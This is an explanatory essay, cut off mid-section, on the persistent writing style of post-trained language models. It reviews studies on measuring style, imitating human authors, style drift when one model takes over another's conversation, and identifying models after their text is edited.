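# What language models' persistent writing style shows about how deeply post-training changes them

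## What is a stylistic fingerprint, and what would it mean for post-training to be deep?

A stylistic fingerprint is a pattern of stylistic choices regular enough to identify who, or what, wrote a text. Large language models that act as assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have fingerprints that many readers can recognise unaided. These fingerprints tend to persist. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that assistant models kept writing in a dense, noun-heavy style even when the prompt called for informal speech. Much of this style seems to come from post-training, the stage of development that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Whether its persistence also shows that post-training changes a model deeply depends on what "deeply" means, and people use the word in several ways.

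### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. It generates text by repeating this prediction one token at a time. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2025), gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a page that opens with one quiz question often contains more. The model may well have stored the answer, but the prompt hasn't made it the most likely continuation.

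In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the answers, so that the model learns to produce replies rather than questions. Special markers around each message show whose turn it is. After this stage, the model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 such examples, while more recent open recipes use about a million.

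Preference optimisation works on whole answers. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering; the other talks vaguely about light and "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater (now often another model) picks the first. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called the reward model is trained on many such pairs to score answers. A logistic curve converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a lead of 2 corresponds to about 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Rayleigh scattering answer is both more exact and more formal, so picking it rewards both qualities, and the reward model can't infer from a single pair which one led to the choice.

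Developers hold this process back with a penalty. They maximise

$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer to where they started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective straight from the pairs, without a separate reward model. After either method the reply about France would typically come out warmer and fuller: Paris, a remark about the Seine, perhaps an offer to say more.

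The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name and described replacing the reward model with a function that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with the correct one. If asked for the capital of France, a model with a lot of this training would typically write out some reasoning before it answered. A checker that looks only for the right city would reward a curt "Paris" and a chatty paragraph about Paris equally, so it doesn't directly push the model toward either style.

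*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole pipeline of this kind, with the data and intermediate versions of the model public. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining, then about nine days for SFT, DPO and RLVR together. Some of those nine days went on trying out settings and on evaluation, and a later version had another 21 days of reinforcement learning, so the number of days is a poor guide to how much each stage changes the model. The team also included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase of the base model's training, to prepare it for post-training. A base model may therefore already have seen a fair amount of assistant-like text, and a comparison between base and tuned models may miss any style learned from it.

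Developers also don't all run the stages in this order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 went from SFT to reinforcement learning, back to SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then to reinforcement learning again. "Post-training" covers all of these recipes, which is one reason to be careful with general statements about its effects.

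### How to measure a style

In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues define a linguistic style as "distinctive patterns in language use for an object of study". The object may be a person, a group or a genre, and the patterns should not mainly reflect meaning. They quote a joke post about a graduate student who, on a video call with his advisor, "feels like the victim of a home invasion". When prompted for Wikipedia-like prose, GPT-5.2 writes that he experiences "the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space". This version describes more or less the same event without the joke.

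The oldest way to measure such a difference is to count function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which do mostly grammatical work. *Creative Priming* (2026) notes that their frequencies depend little on topic and that scholars have used them to settle questions of authorship since the 1960s. The paper uses them to check whether a training method that seems to diversify a model's answers changes their content or only their style. One method, DARLING, doubled the use of lists and shifted function-word frequencies the most, which suggests that much of its apparent novelty was a change of style.

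Grammar describes style in finer detail. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a set of 67 features, most of them grammatical. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes how he reduced them to six dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative, based on which features tend to occur together across 23 registers of writing and speech. A register is the grammar and vocabulary typical of a kind of situation. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its features.

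Two of the features, nominalisations and present participial clauses, matter a good deal for language models. A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as "improvement" and "cooperation" in "The improvement of the road required the cooperation of the residents." The same sentence without nominalisations would be "To improve the road, the residents had to cooperate." An example of a present participial clause is "Holding the map" in "Holding the map, Tom led the group back to the car park."

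Longer texts contain more of everything, so researchers compare rates:

$$\text{rate} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{occurrences}}{\text{words}}$$

Suppose a 2,000-word sample of human essays contains 30 nominalisations, and a 1,500-word sample of a model's essays on the same topics contains 48. The human rate is 15 per 1,000 words and the model's is 32, a ratio of about 2.1. Dividing the raw counts would give 1.6, because the model wrote less. These counts are invented, but Reinhart and colleagues measured the same ratio for nominalisations in GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's assistant models.

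The accuracy of such counts depends on the rules behind them. CRAN's *Package {pseudobibeR}*, the manual for a program that counts Biber's features, defines nominalisations as nouns ending in -tion, -ment, -ness or -ity. *NOMZ Nominalizations*, which documents the rule in a related program, lists exceptions for words like "city" and "apartment", which have these endings but aren't nominalisations. The rule also misses some nominalisations. In GPT-5.2's version of the joke, it would count "interaction" but not "intrusion", which ends in -sion. Because pseudobibeR relies on automatic part-of-speech tagging, CRAN also warns of unreliable results for texts with irregular spelling or punctuation, which are common in casual human writing. *Neurobiber* (2025) presents a much faster neural tagger with 96 features, but it records only whether a feature is present in each stretch of 100 tokens, so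 it doesn't distinguish a stretch with one nominalisation from a stretch with five.

Word frequencies are easier to collect but also easier to misread. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, but 77% of its texts did not contain the word. A base version of Meta's Llama 3 used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. A ratio that large can reflect a habit or an accident, and telling which requires checking how the word is distributed across the texts.

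Style embeddings use a neural network instead of a fixed list of features. The network turns each text into a long list of numbers, which is a point in space, and training moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart. If one author writes only about football and another only about ballet, the network can separate them by topic without learning anything about style, so careful researchers train on pairs of different authors who write about the same subject. Even then, Wegmann and colleagues found that embeddings meant to capture individual habits grouped essays by the writers' native language. But style embeddings can detect differences that measures of meaning miss. In the same survey, style embeddings distinguished Gemini's reasoning traces from DeepSeek's on identical problems, where embeddings of meaning overlapped.

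*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) tested whether linear probes could recover properties like word length, capitalisation and punctuation density from networks trained on an authorship task. The probes worked equally well on networks whose performance at the task differed fourfold, and the pretrained network already encoded those properties before authorship training. The performance gap plausibly came from how the networks used the information.

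A trained classifier predicts who wrote a text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) combines 25 features of length, layout and repetition with 17 stylistic ones, thousands of word and letter sequences, and an embedding of meaning. Some of these are plainly not style, so high accuracy from the combination shows that a trace exists but not what it consists of. The paper also defines a model's fingerprint relative to "a fixed generation setup", which is sensible because the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) can change a model's style. In the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), GPT-3.5 with the original ChatGPT system prompt was closer in style to newer OpenAI models than to itself with a minimal system prompt.

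Classifiers also generalize poorly. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human text from a single model's, and these were typically right 93–98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts. Accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, a different model in a different genre, and the classifiers trained on base models' text did no better than chance.

Commercial AI-text detectors, such as those of GPTZero and Pangram, are also classifiers, trained on far more data. They score how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. This is useful to a teacher or an editor, but less useful for studying the style itself, because the score does not show which features produced it. A low score may mean that the text reads like a person's, or only that it comes from a model, genre or editing tool that the training data did not cover.

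### Four senses of depth

Suppose a good instrument finds the same style in nearly everything a model writes. The "depth" of the training that put it there could refer to at least four quantities.

Reach is how much of a model's behaviour the change affects. Size is how much information is needed to produce the change, for instance the length of the shortest instruction or the smallest set of examples that would do it. Location is where in the network the change sits, and especially how concentrated it is, from a single layer or a single direction in the activations to the whole network. Persistence is what the change survives.

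These need not go together, as a system prompt shows. Lambert mentions a fourteen-word prompt that tells a chatbot always to answer in the style of a pirate. Its reach is enormous, since it alters practically every sentence the model writes. But it changes none of the network's weights, and deleting it undoes the effect completely.

A change can also be large in size but small in reach. If we trained a model to recite a directory of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers, almost none of its users would notice a difference. But each number takes about 33 bits to specify, so the whole directory takes about four megabytes, far more than the pirate example needs.

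In this scheme, the KL penalty in preference optimisation measures reach, although it looks like a measure of size. A model trained to answer everything in capital letters would have a large KL divergence from the earlier model, which gave such answers very little probability, even though the rule can be stated in one line.

A style that persists under prompting may not persist under further training. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and relies on what the model has learned about following prompts, while further training changes the weights, including those that govern how the model treats instructions. If the training for capital letters had included many requests for lower case, each answered in capitals, then asking the model for lower case would fail, and cleverer prompts probably would too. A few hundred ordinary examples might still be enough to retrain it.

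A persistent style is evidence about two of these senses, reach and survival under prompting. If a model writes in the same style in answers about tax law and in love poems, that is direct evidence of reach, at least for style. If the style remains when a user asks for a different one, it survives prompting. Neither observation shows how large the change is, where in the network it is, or what further training would do to it. For example, the claim that post-training is superficial is mostly about size, so it could be true even if no prompt could change the style. Answering these other questions requires experiments that examine the inside of the network and train the model further.

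## Can a tuned model drop its usual style when asked?

Tuned models do change their style on request, but seldom completely. A single word such as "friendly" in the instructions has a clear effect, and a model that takes over a conversation from another model picks up some of the other model's habits without being told to. Imitating an ordinary person is much harder, and even some of the best models available in early 2026 mostly failed at it. What this failure shows about post-training depends on whether the models can't write differently or merely tend not to.

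### Continuing someone else's text

Reinhart and colleagues gave their models a long sample of the style to match, not just an adjective describing it. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news reports, fiction, blog posts, scripts and podcast transcripts, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. Each model received the first chunk and an instruction to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared the result with the second chunk, the human author's actual continuation. Both continuations share a topic, a genre and a starting point, so a consistent difference in grammar is unlikely to come from the subject matter.

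The six models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). All of them date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, so the main analysis included only the 8,290 texts that all six had continued. This excluded almost a third of the texts, which could affect the results if the models mostly refused to continue the rawest writing, where a polished continuation would have stood out most.

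GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the rate people did, and nominalisations at 2.1 times. One of its sentences about a wrestling match has two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used "that" clauses as subjects ("That he lost surprised nobody") 2.6 times as often as people did, and passives without an agent about half as often. The word "amidst", which few readers would notice in a novel but which is odd in a news report or a podcast, appeared in 27% of GPT-4o's texts. Tuned models also used certain obscenities at less than a hundredth of the human rate.

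A random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees, assigned each text to one of seven sources (the human authors or one of the six models). It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. That figure understates the gap between people and models, because most errors confused two sizes of the same model. The random forest classified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

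The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the tuned versions, which used participial clauses two to five times as often as people. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features was about 75% accurate on the base models' texts, well below its accuracy on the tuned models' texts. Each base model shares its pretraining with its tuned version, so the extra difference from human writing must have arisen after pretraining. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because continuing a text is all they do. A tuned model receives the same chunk as part of a request and must infer what kind of reply to give. The tuned Llama models sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", which no human author would have written at that point.

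Accuracy fell sharply on the GPT-3.5 abstracts mentioned earlier, but the classifiers trained on tuned models' writing still beat chance. A tuned model's style in one genre is therefore only a rough guide to another model's style in a different genre.

The design also lacks a condition in which the same models write without being told to match the author, so it shows the style of the imitations but not how much the instruction changed it. Without that instruction, GPT-4o might have used participial clauses at eight times the human rate, or at the same 5.3 times. The models also had only one attempt. In Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, a Carnegie Mellon University account of the study, David West Brown, one of the researchers, points out that human writers revise repeatedly, whereas the study tested whether a model could produce a plausible one-off.

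*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* also objects that 500 words of a text already contain the grammar of its register, so a model can continue the pattern without knowing which register the situation calls for. Its prompts instead described the situation, such as who is talking to whom and about what, and left out the original text. Seven tuned open models then wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. For each register, the researchers measured the distance between the models' texts and human texts across Biber's 67 features, and compared it with the distance between two random samples of human texts.

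In every register, each model's writing differed more from the human texts than two human samples differed from each other, and the gap was largest in conversation. The models still overused participial clauses and nominalisations in nearly all cases, the exception being Alibaba's Qwen 3 models when writing stories. Rewording the conversation prompts changed the distances but not the models' ranking. The story prompts started the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is typical assistant language and could well have pushed the story that followed towards the same style.

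*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) cites a finding by Clark and colleagues that models from several labs now write in a dense style that saves tokens but is harder for people to read. So newer models still share at least the density of the 2024 models' writing.

### Imitating one person

Matching a person's style is a different task from matching a genre. Most people who want a model to write like them can give it only some old emails or posts, not a half-finished text or a linguist's description of their habits. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation using news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 everyday authors. They summarised a text that each author had written, gave a model the summary and five other samples by the same author, and asked it to write the text. As a baseline, some of the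 models also wrote from the summary alone, a comparison that Reinhart and colleagues' design lacks.

One test used a verifier, a classifier that predicts whether two texts have the same author. The table shows how often it attributed GPT-4o's version to the original's author.

| Genre | Verifier's accuracy on human texts | GPT-4o accepted, summary only | GPT-4o accepted, summary and five samples |
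|---|---|---|---|
| News | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 88% | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 91% | 8% | 19% |

The high figures for news and emails are weak evidence about style. GPT-4o passed 93% of the time on news without seeing any of the journalist's writing, presumably because the summary gave it the journalist's subject and the verifier responds to content as well as style. The gain from the samples is a better measure, and it was modest, at seven points for forum posts and eleven for blogs, where there was the most room to improve.

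Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed scores very little. The choice of samples mattered more, but its effect was inconsistent. Using samples about as long as the target text raised the share of forum posts that the detector GPTZero classified as human from 11% to 52%, but lowered it for emails from 37% to 24%. Giving the model the opening of the real text, at most 50 words, raised that share in all four genres. On blogs it rose from 9% to 22%, while the verifier's acceptance rate fell from 19% to 15%, so writing that seems more human evidently doesn't always seem more like a particular person's.

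These models are also out of date. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six that were current in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. From more than 2,000 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 with the most consistent style. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked it to write another, about a product from a different category. A simple prompt asked for little more than that, while a complex prompt added explicit guidance on style and a strong warning not to copy.

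The researchers measured the results with a style embedding. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, two by different people were 0.37 apart, and a cut-off of 0.26 best separated the two groups. The researchers chose only authors whose reviews were all less than 0.26 apart from each other. The models' imitations almost never met this cut-off. Claude Opus 4.5 met it in 2% of cases with the simple prompt and 3% with the complex one, Grok 4.1 Fast in 3% with the simple prompt and none with the complex one, and both versions of GPT-5.2 in none with either prompt.

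Gemini 3 Pro looked like the exception, with 29% and 36%, largely because it copied sentences from the samples, with or without the warning. Its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples under the simple prompt and 690 under the complex one, compared with only 58 between two sets of reviews by the same human authors. One of the copied sentences was "And THAT is all that matters to me".

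The averages are more telling than the success rates. It would be unfair to expect a perfect impersonation from three reviews, and a human ghostwriter might fail as well. But GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 away from the reviewer they were meant to imitate, further than the 0.37 that separates two different people. So the texts did not simply land on the wrong human being. They stayed apart from the human reviews as a group, which is what one would expect if the model's own style were still showing through. (The embedding network learned from human authors on Reddit, so its distances to machine-written text may be less reliable than those between people.)

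### What a style instruction changes

Models respond readily when asked to adopt a named quality rather than a person's style. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to be, one at a time, each of 13 adjectives that chatbot developers commonly use, such as "friendly", "professional" and "curious". Another model then compared each reply with a neutral one of about the same length and judged which showed more of each of the 13 qualities. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference to that quality.

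The instructions generally had their intended effect, but they also changed other qualities. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made it noticeably less professional for most of the models. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, the friendly reply won on professionalism in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. Across all pairs of different qualities, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The effects weren't symmetrical, since asking for helpful everyday replies made them more outgoing, while asking for outgoing ones made them less helpful.

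The wording of one model, Gemma 4, suggests that this happens because the model answers a request for one quality with several habits at once. Its friendly replies added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", offers of help and good wishes, which all make a text less restrained and professional. The researchers tried to correct the largest side effect for each model with requests such as "Please be friendly but professional". This raised the neglected quality by 28.5 points on average but lowered the one originally requested by 13.5 points. Training the models on such corrected replies lowered the requested quality even more, by 22 points with SFT and 27 with DPO.

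These results count against the idea that a tuned model has one fixed style. We can learn less from them about whether it can stop sounding like an assistant, since an assistant can be either friendly or professional. The study also didn't include human writers. People told to be friendly probably sound less professional too, so some of the bundling of traits may reflect how people, or the judging model, use these words.

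### Adapting without being asked

People adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, often without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2026) tested for it by having models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, after at least five turns by the original speakers. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations. The 16 models were versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, half of them base models and half tuned.

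For length and for function words, the measure of convergence was

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values for the reply and for the turn before it. If one speaker uses 12 words and the other answers with 8, the score is 0.8. An answer of 36 words would score 0.5. The researchers also counted how many proper nouns a reply repeated and how many of its words were new, and they compared each model with the original human reply and with a random line from the same collection.

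Nearly all the models adapted to the conversation in some respect. The base models often matched the other speaker more closely than the real human reply did. Tuned models generally matched the speaker less closely, which often brought them nearer to human behaviour. The exception was proper nouns, which tuned models repeated more than people do.

Overusing certain words seems to explain part of the tuned models' lower scores. Told that the over-the-counter medicine is on that shelf, the largest Gemma base model replied "Thank you," while the tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" That reply is fine, but the tuned Gemma models used conjunctions so often that they matched the other speaker less. The base models' high scores also overstate how much they adapted to the other speaker. Only 27% of the turns to be matched contained a quantifier such as "many" or "some".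 The largest Llama base model used few quantifiers whether or not the other speaker had just used one, so it matched most turns by leaving them out.

The models' first replies also tended to resemble the earlier turns of the speaker they replaced more than those of the other speaker. This suggests that the earlier turns attributed to a model influence how it writes. If so, presenting someone else's writing as the model's own earlier turns should be an effective way to change its style.

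*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tests whether a model picks up another model's style when it takes over a conversation. The practical concern is that a reseller could start a conversation with an expensive model and secretly switch to a cheaper one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four turns, and a different model answered from the fifth turn on. The user's messages were scripted in advance, so they could not reveal which model had replied. A neural classifier trained to distinguish 11 models scored how much the new model's reply resembled the earlier model's writing. The baseline was the new model's reply at the same point in a conversation it had conducted alone.

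Taking over the conversation shifted the score towards the earlier model by 6.52 logits on average over ten pairs of models. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so this shift multiplies the odds by almost 700. If the classifier had put the chance that Sonnet wrote a reply at 0.01%, the same shift would raise it to about 6%. This is a large change, but it didn't completely disguise the new model. After a takeover from Sonnet, the classifier still recognised 72% of DeepSeek's replies as not Sonnet's, down from 97%, and 54% of those by the smaller Claude Haiku, down from 87%.

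The new model might have copied phrases or stuck to the same subject matter, so Tian rewrote the history in several ways. When a third-party model restated the earlier replies in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits, depending on which model did the restating. When the history had the same content in the style of a third model, the new replies moved towards that third model by 1.96 logits (1.14 with a stricter rule for discarding bad paraphrases). Copying was rare, with only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies appearing in the history. Formatting such as headings and bullet points explained 63% of the shift when a cheaper model from the same company took over, but only 23% for the open models, and broader aspects of style explained the rest.

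Six turns after the new model took over the conversation, the shift was still 6.24 logits. That figure suggests almost no fading, although Tian also describes a shift that declined within the first turn or two and then stayed above zero up to turn 12. In either case, the earlier model's replies were still part of the new model's input every time it answered. Replacing them with restatements in the new model's own style removed most of the lasting effect for the open models, so the influence comes from the context, much like that of a system prompt.

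Models also differed in how far they shifted. When the roles were reversed and an open model had begun the conversation, Sonnet moved towards that model by 3.98 logits and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 0.21, compared with 6.8 to 12.9 for open models taking over. The largest shifts therefore came from models that are not the strongest available.

### Do examples move style more than instructions do?

Tian's result suggests that conversation history may change a model's style more effectively than explicit requests, since four turns of history did what requests often fail to do. A failed experiment in the same paper also supports this. Tian tried to get two open models, GLM-4.5-Air and OLMo, to rewrite replies in another model's style, with three passages as a guide, but the style hardly changed. Rewrites meant to be in two different styles were at most 1.5 logits apart, compared with 15 to 24 for the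 originals, and the classifier attributed 38% of OLMo's rewrites to OLMo. Yet GLM-4.5-Air shifted by about 5 logits towards Sonnet when it simply continued one of Sonnet's conversations.

In other experiments, instructions worked better than examples. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, had models answer questions under combinations of 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", and then trained a decoder to predict the instructions from an answer's style embedding. Given a human-written text, the decoder lists instructions for writing in that style. Ministral 8B, a small open model, came 26% closer to the human text in the embedding when it followed this list than when it was shown the text and asked to match its style. The advantage held with two other embeddings not used in training.

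*Show and Tell* (2025) studied the style of code written by language models. Examples made the code shorter, but instructions shortened it more. When the models had to extend their code in a later turn, the instructions still worked, but the examples had largely lost their effect.

The conflict comes partly from where the examples are placed. In Tian's conversations, they appear in the context as the model's own previous turns, so the obvious thing to do is continue in the same style. When a model is given a writing sample and asked to imitate it, it has to work out which features to adopt. Ministral seems to have been poor at this step, which the decoder did for it. When asked to describe a text's style, Ministral produced descriptions that matched the true instructions less well than randomly picked instructions did, though the random ones had the advantage of being in the right format.

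The targets differ as well. Tian's models moved from one assistant's style to another's, a much smaller change than moving from an assistant's style to that of a person who writes Amazon reviews. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found that giving models up to three human texts as examples brought only minor improvements in most cases, although Llama 3.1 8B got considerably closer to human stories and news reports. An experiment would settle the question if it used one model, one human target and one measure of style, and presented the same passages once as the model's earlier turns, once as samples and once as a list of instructions.

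### Inability, weak prompts or a trained preference

A tuned model may imitate a style poorly for at least three reasons. The network may be unable to produce the style, because it never learned it or because post-training erased it. The prompt may not convey the style well enough. Or the network can produce the style and the prompt is clear, but post-training has made the default style so much more probable that the request doesn't overcome it. A "preference" for the default style here means only this difference in probability.

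One can test how much the prompt contributes to the failure by changing it while keeping the model fixed. Kim and Jurgens's improvement of 26% came from the prompt alone, so weak prompts must explain some of the failure, at least for a small model. But the obvious remedies have mostly helped little. Gupta and Ishihara's guidance on style made little difference to most models and pushed Grok further from its targets. Wang and colleagues gained almost nothing from extra samples. A better prompt may still exist, however many have failed.

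Reinhart and colleagues instead kept the task fixed and changed the model, comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. The base model used grammatical features at close to human rates in the same genres, so pretraining had supplied the ability. It is therefore hard to blame the tuned model's dense prose on a general limitation of language models. If the problem were simply a lack of skill, larger models should also do better, but neither Reinhart and colleagues nor the later study of seven open models found that size made texts reliably more human.

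It is less clear whether tuning erased the ability or only outweighed it, and the answer may differ from feature to feature. The missing obscenities look like a preference, since a model that has read much of the web presumably knows the words and developers have reasons to discourage them. There is no equally good reason to think that developers wanted more participial clauses. Tian's experiments show that a tuned model can depart from its default style in the right context, so tuning had not erased its ability to write in the styles tested. When a simulated reseller drew eight replies from the cheaper model and kept the one most like the expensive model, a detection test caught 78% of such sessions, down from 90%. The cheaper model therefore already wrote closer matches some of the time, though the target was again another assistant.

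Open models would allow a more direct test when the target is a human author's style. Researchers could compare the probabilities a tuned model assigns to the author's real continuation and to its own default continuation, with and without the style prompt. If the prompt made the author's text much more likely, but still less likely than the default, that would be good evidence that the model prefers its default style. If the prompt had no effect on the probability of the author's text, the model either failed to extract the style from the prompt or could no longer use it. None of the studies above reports this measurement.

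Further training can also distinguish between the explanations, as in the experiments on fine-tuning with an author's books and the "Computational Turing Test", but the amount of training matters. If a few dozen examples restore a style, the model probably had the ability all along, whereas a model trained on thousands of pages by one author may have learned something new.

Tuned models may be unable to imitate individual writers. Three reviews may not contain enough information to identify a person's habits, and the evidence from Llama 3 concerns whole genres. A control experiment could give a base model the same three Amazon reviews, followed by the heading of a fourth, and test whether its continuation falls within the reviewer's usual range. If it did, the tuned model's failure would have to come from post-training. If it didn't, much of what looks like a persistent assistant style would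 be due to the ordinary difficulty of writing like someone else.

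## What still identifies a model after its text is edited?

Word choice, grammar and the organisation of a text still identify a model after an editor removes its best-known habits. Heavy rewriting makes the source much harder to recognise, but accuracy has stayed above chance in every editing experiment so far. A model's fingerprint seems to consist mostly of many small preferences that no reader would notice individually.

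### Word choice without word order

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five assistants from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Because every model had answered the same prompts, the classifier could not rely on topic. Asking for a particular length or format made the models only slightly harder to identify. With four smaller open models, a request for a single short paragraph lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and a request for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

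The researchers then altered the five assistants' answers and trained a new classifier on each version. Accuracy was still 95.1% after they removed punctuation and formatting marks. It was 88.9% after they also put the words in random order, which left the classifier with only word frequencies to use. Accuracy fell sharply, to 39.1%, only when they shuffled the letters as well.

Word counts alone identify a model so well because small differences add up across many words. Suppose that each of twenty common words occurs 5 times in a typical 500-word answer by one model and 6.5 times in an answer by another. For a single word, chance variation is larger than this difference, and the best possible guess about the source would be right only about 62% of the time. Together, the twenty words occur about 100 times in one model's answers and 130 times in the other's, while chance typically moves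 the total by only 10 or 11. A guess based on the total would be right about 92% of the time. This assumes that the words occur independently, which is only roughly true of real text. Sun and colleagues found differences even among the most common English words, with Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models did.

After GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer, a classifier trained on the paraphrases could still identify the original model with 91.4% accuracy. One trained on Chinese translations was 91.8% accurate. One-paragraph summaries lowered accuracy to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate for guessing. Sun and colleagues infer that models can be identified partly by the meaning of their answers. That seems right, but it also means that their classifier detected more than style. A paraphrase of an answer with six detailed recommendations still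 has six detailed recommendations, probably in the same order. If one model usually gives six and another gives three, a classifier can use that difference whatever the wording.

Some cues in the original answers were much cruder. The first token alone identified the model with about 50% accuracy, partly because GPT-4o often began with words such as "Certainly". Accuracy was 73.1% with all the text replaced by a placeholder and only the formatting kept, such as headings, lists and bold type. Since each kind of cue works fairly well alone, the natural next step is to remove them in turn and measure the remaining accuracy.

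### Removing the cues in turn

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* tests this on one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered 799 mostly open-ended prompts. The researchers first cut words from the beginning and end of each answer, which removes greetings, stock openings and closing offers of help. They then removed formatting and layout, and after that capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis. For the hardest test, they had a language model paraphrase the original answers in full, then applied all three earlier steps to the paraphrases.

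The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier at each stage, for four groups of features and for all of them combined. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the text | Layout, length and repetition | Grammar and vocabulary statistics | Word and letter sequences | Embedding of meaning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
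| Openings and endings cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased, then all of the above | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Word and letter sequences remain the best single guide throughout. In the final row, they keep 61% of their original advantage over the 12.5% that guessing would achieve, as do the statistics on grammar and vocabulary. The embedding keeps 55%. Layout, length and repetition, which a reader would notice first, keep only 27%.

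The fall in accuracy from 81.4% to 55.9% depends partly on the paraphraser. A language model that rewrites eight models' answers adds its own style to all of them, which makes them more alike, and a different paraphraser might have lowered accuracy by more or less. Even so, the combined classifier was more than four times as accurate as guessing on text that had lost its opening, layout, punctuation and most of its original wording.

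Accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of text. Given 50 words of a fully processed answer, the classifier was right about 22% of the time if the words came from the beginning or the middle, and 27% if they came from the end. Given the full answer, it was right about 50% of the time. If the classifier had relied mainly on a few telltale phrases, it's probable that some short excerpts would have been enough to identify the model and that more text would have added little.

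### When people do the editing

A person editing a model's draft can make changes that an automatic paraphraser doesn't, such as adding a family joke or deleting a sentence they would never say. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether such edits are enough to make a draft sound like the person editing it. Their 81 participants chose writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed details to include, received a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

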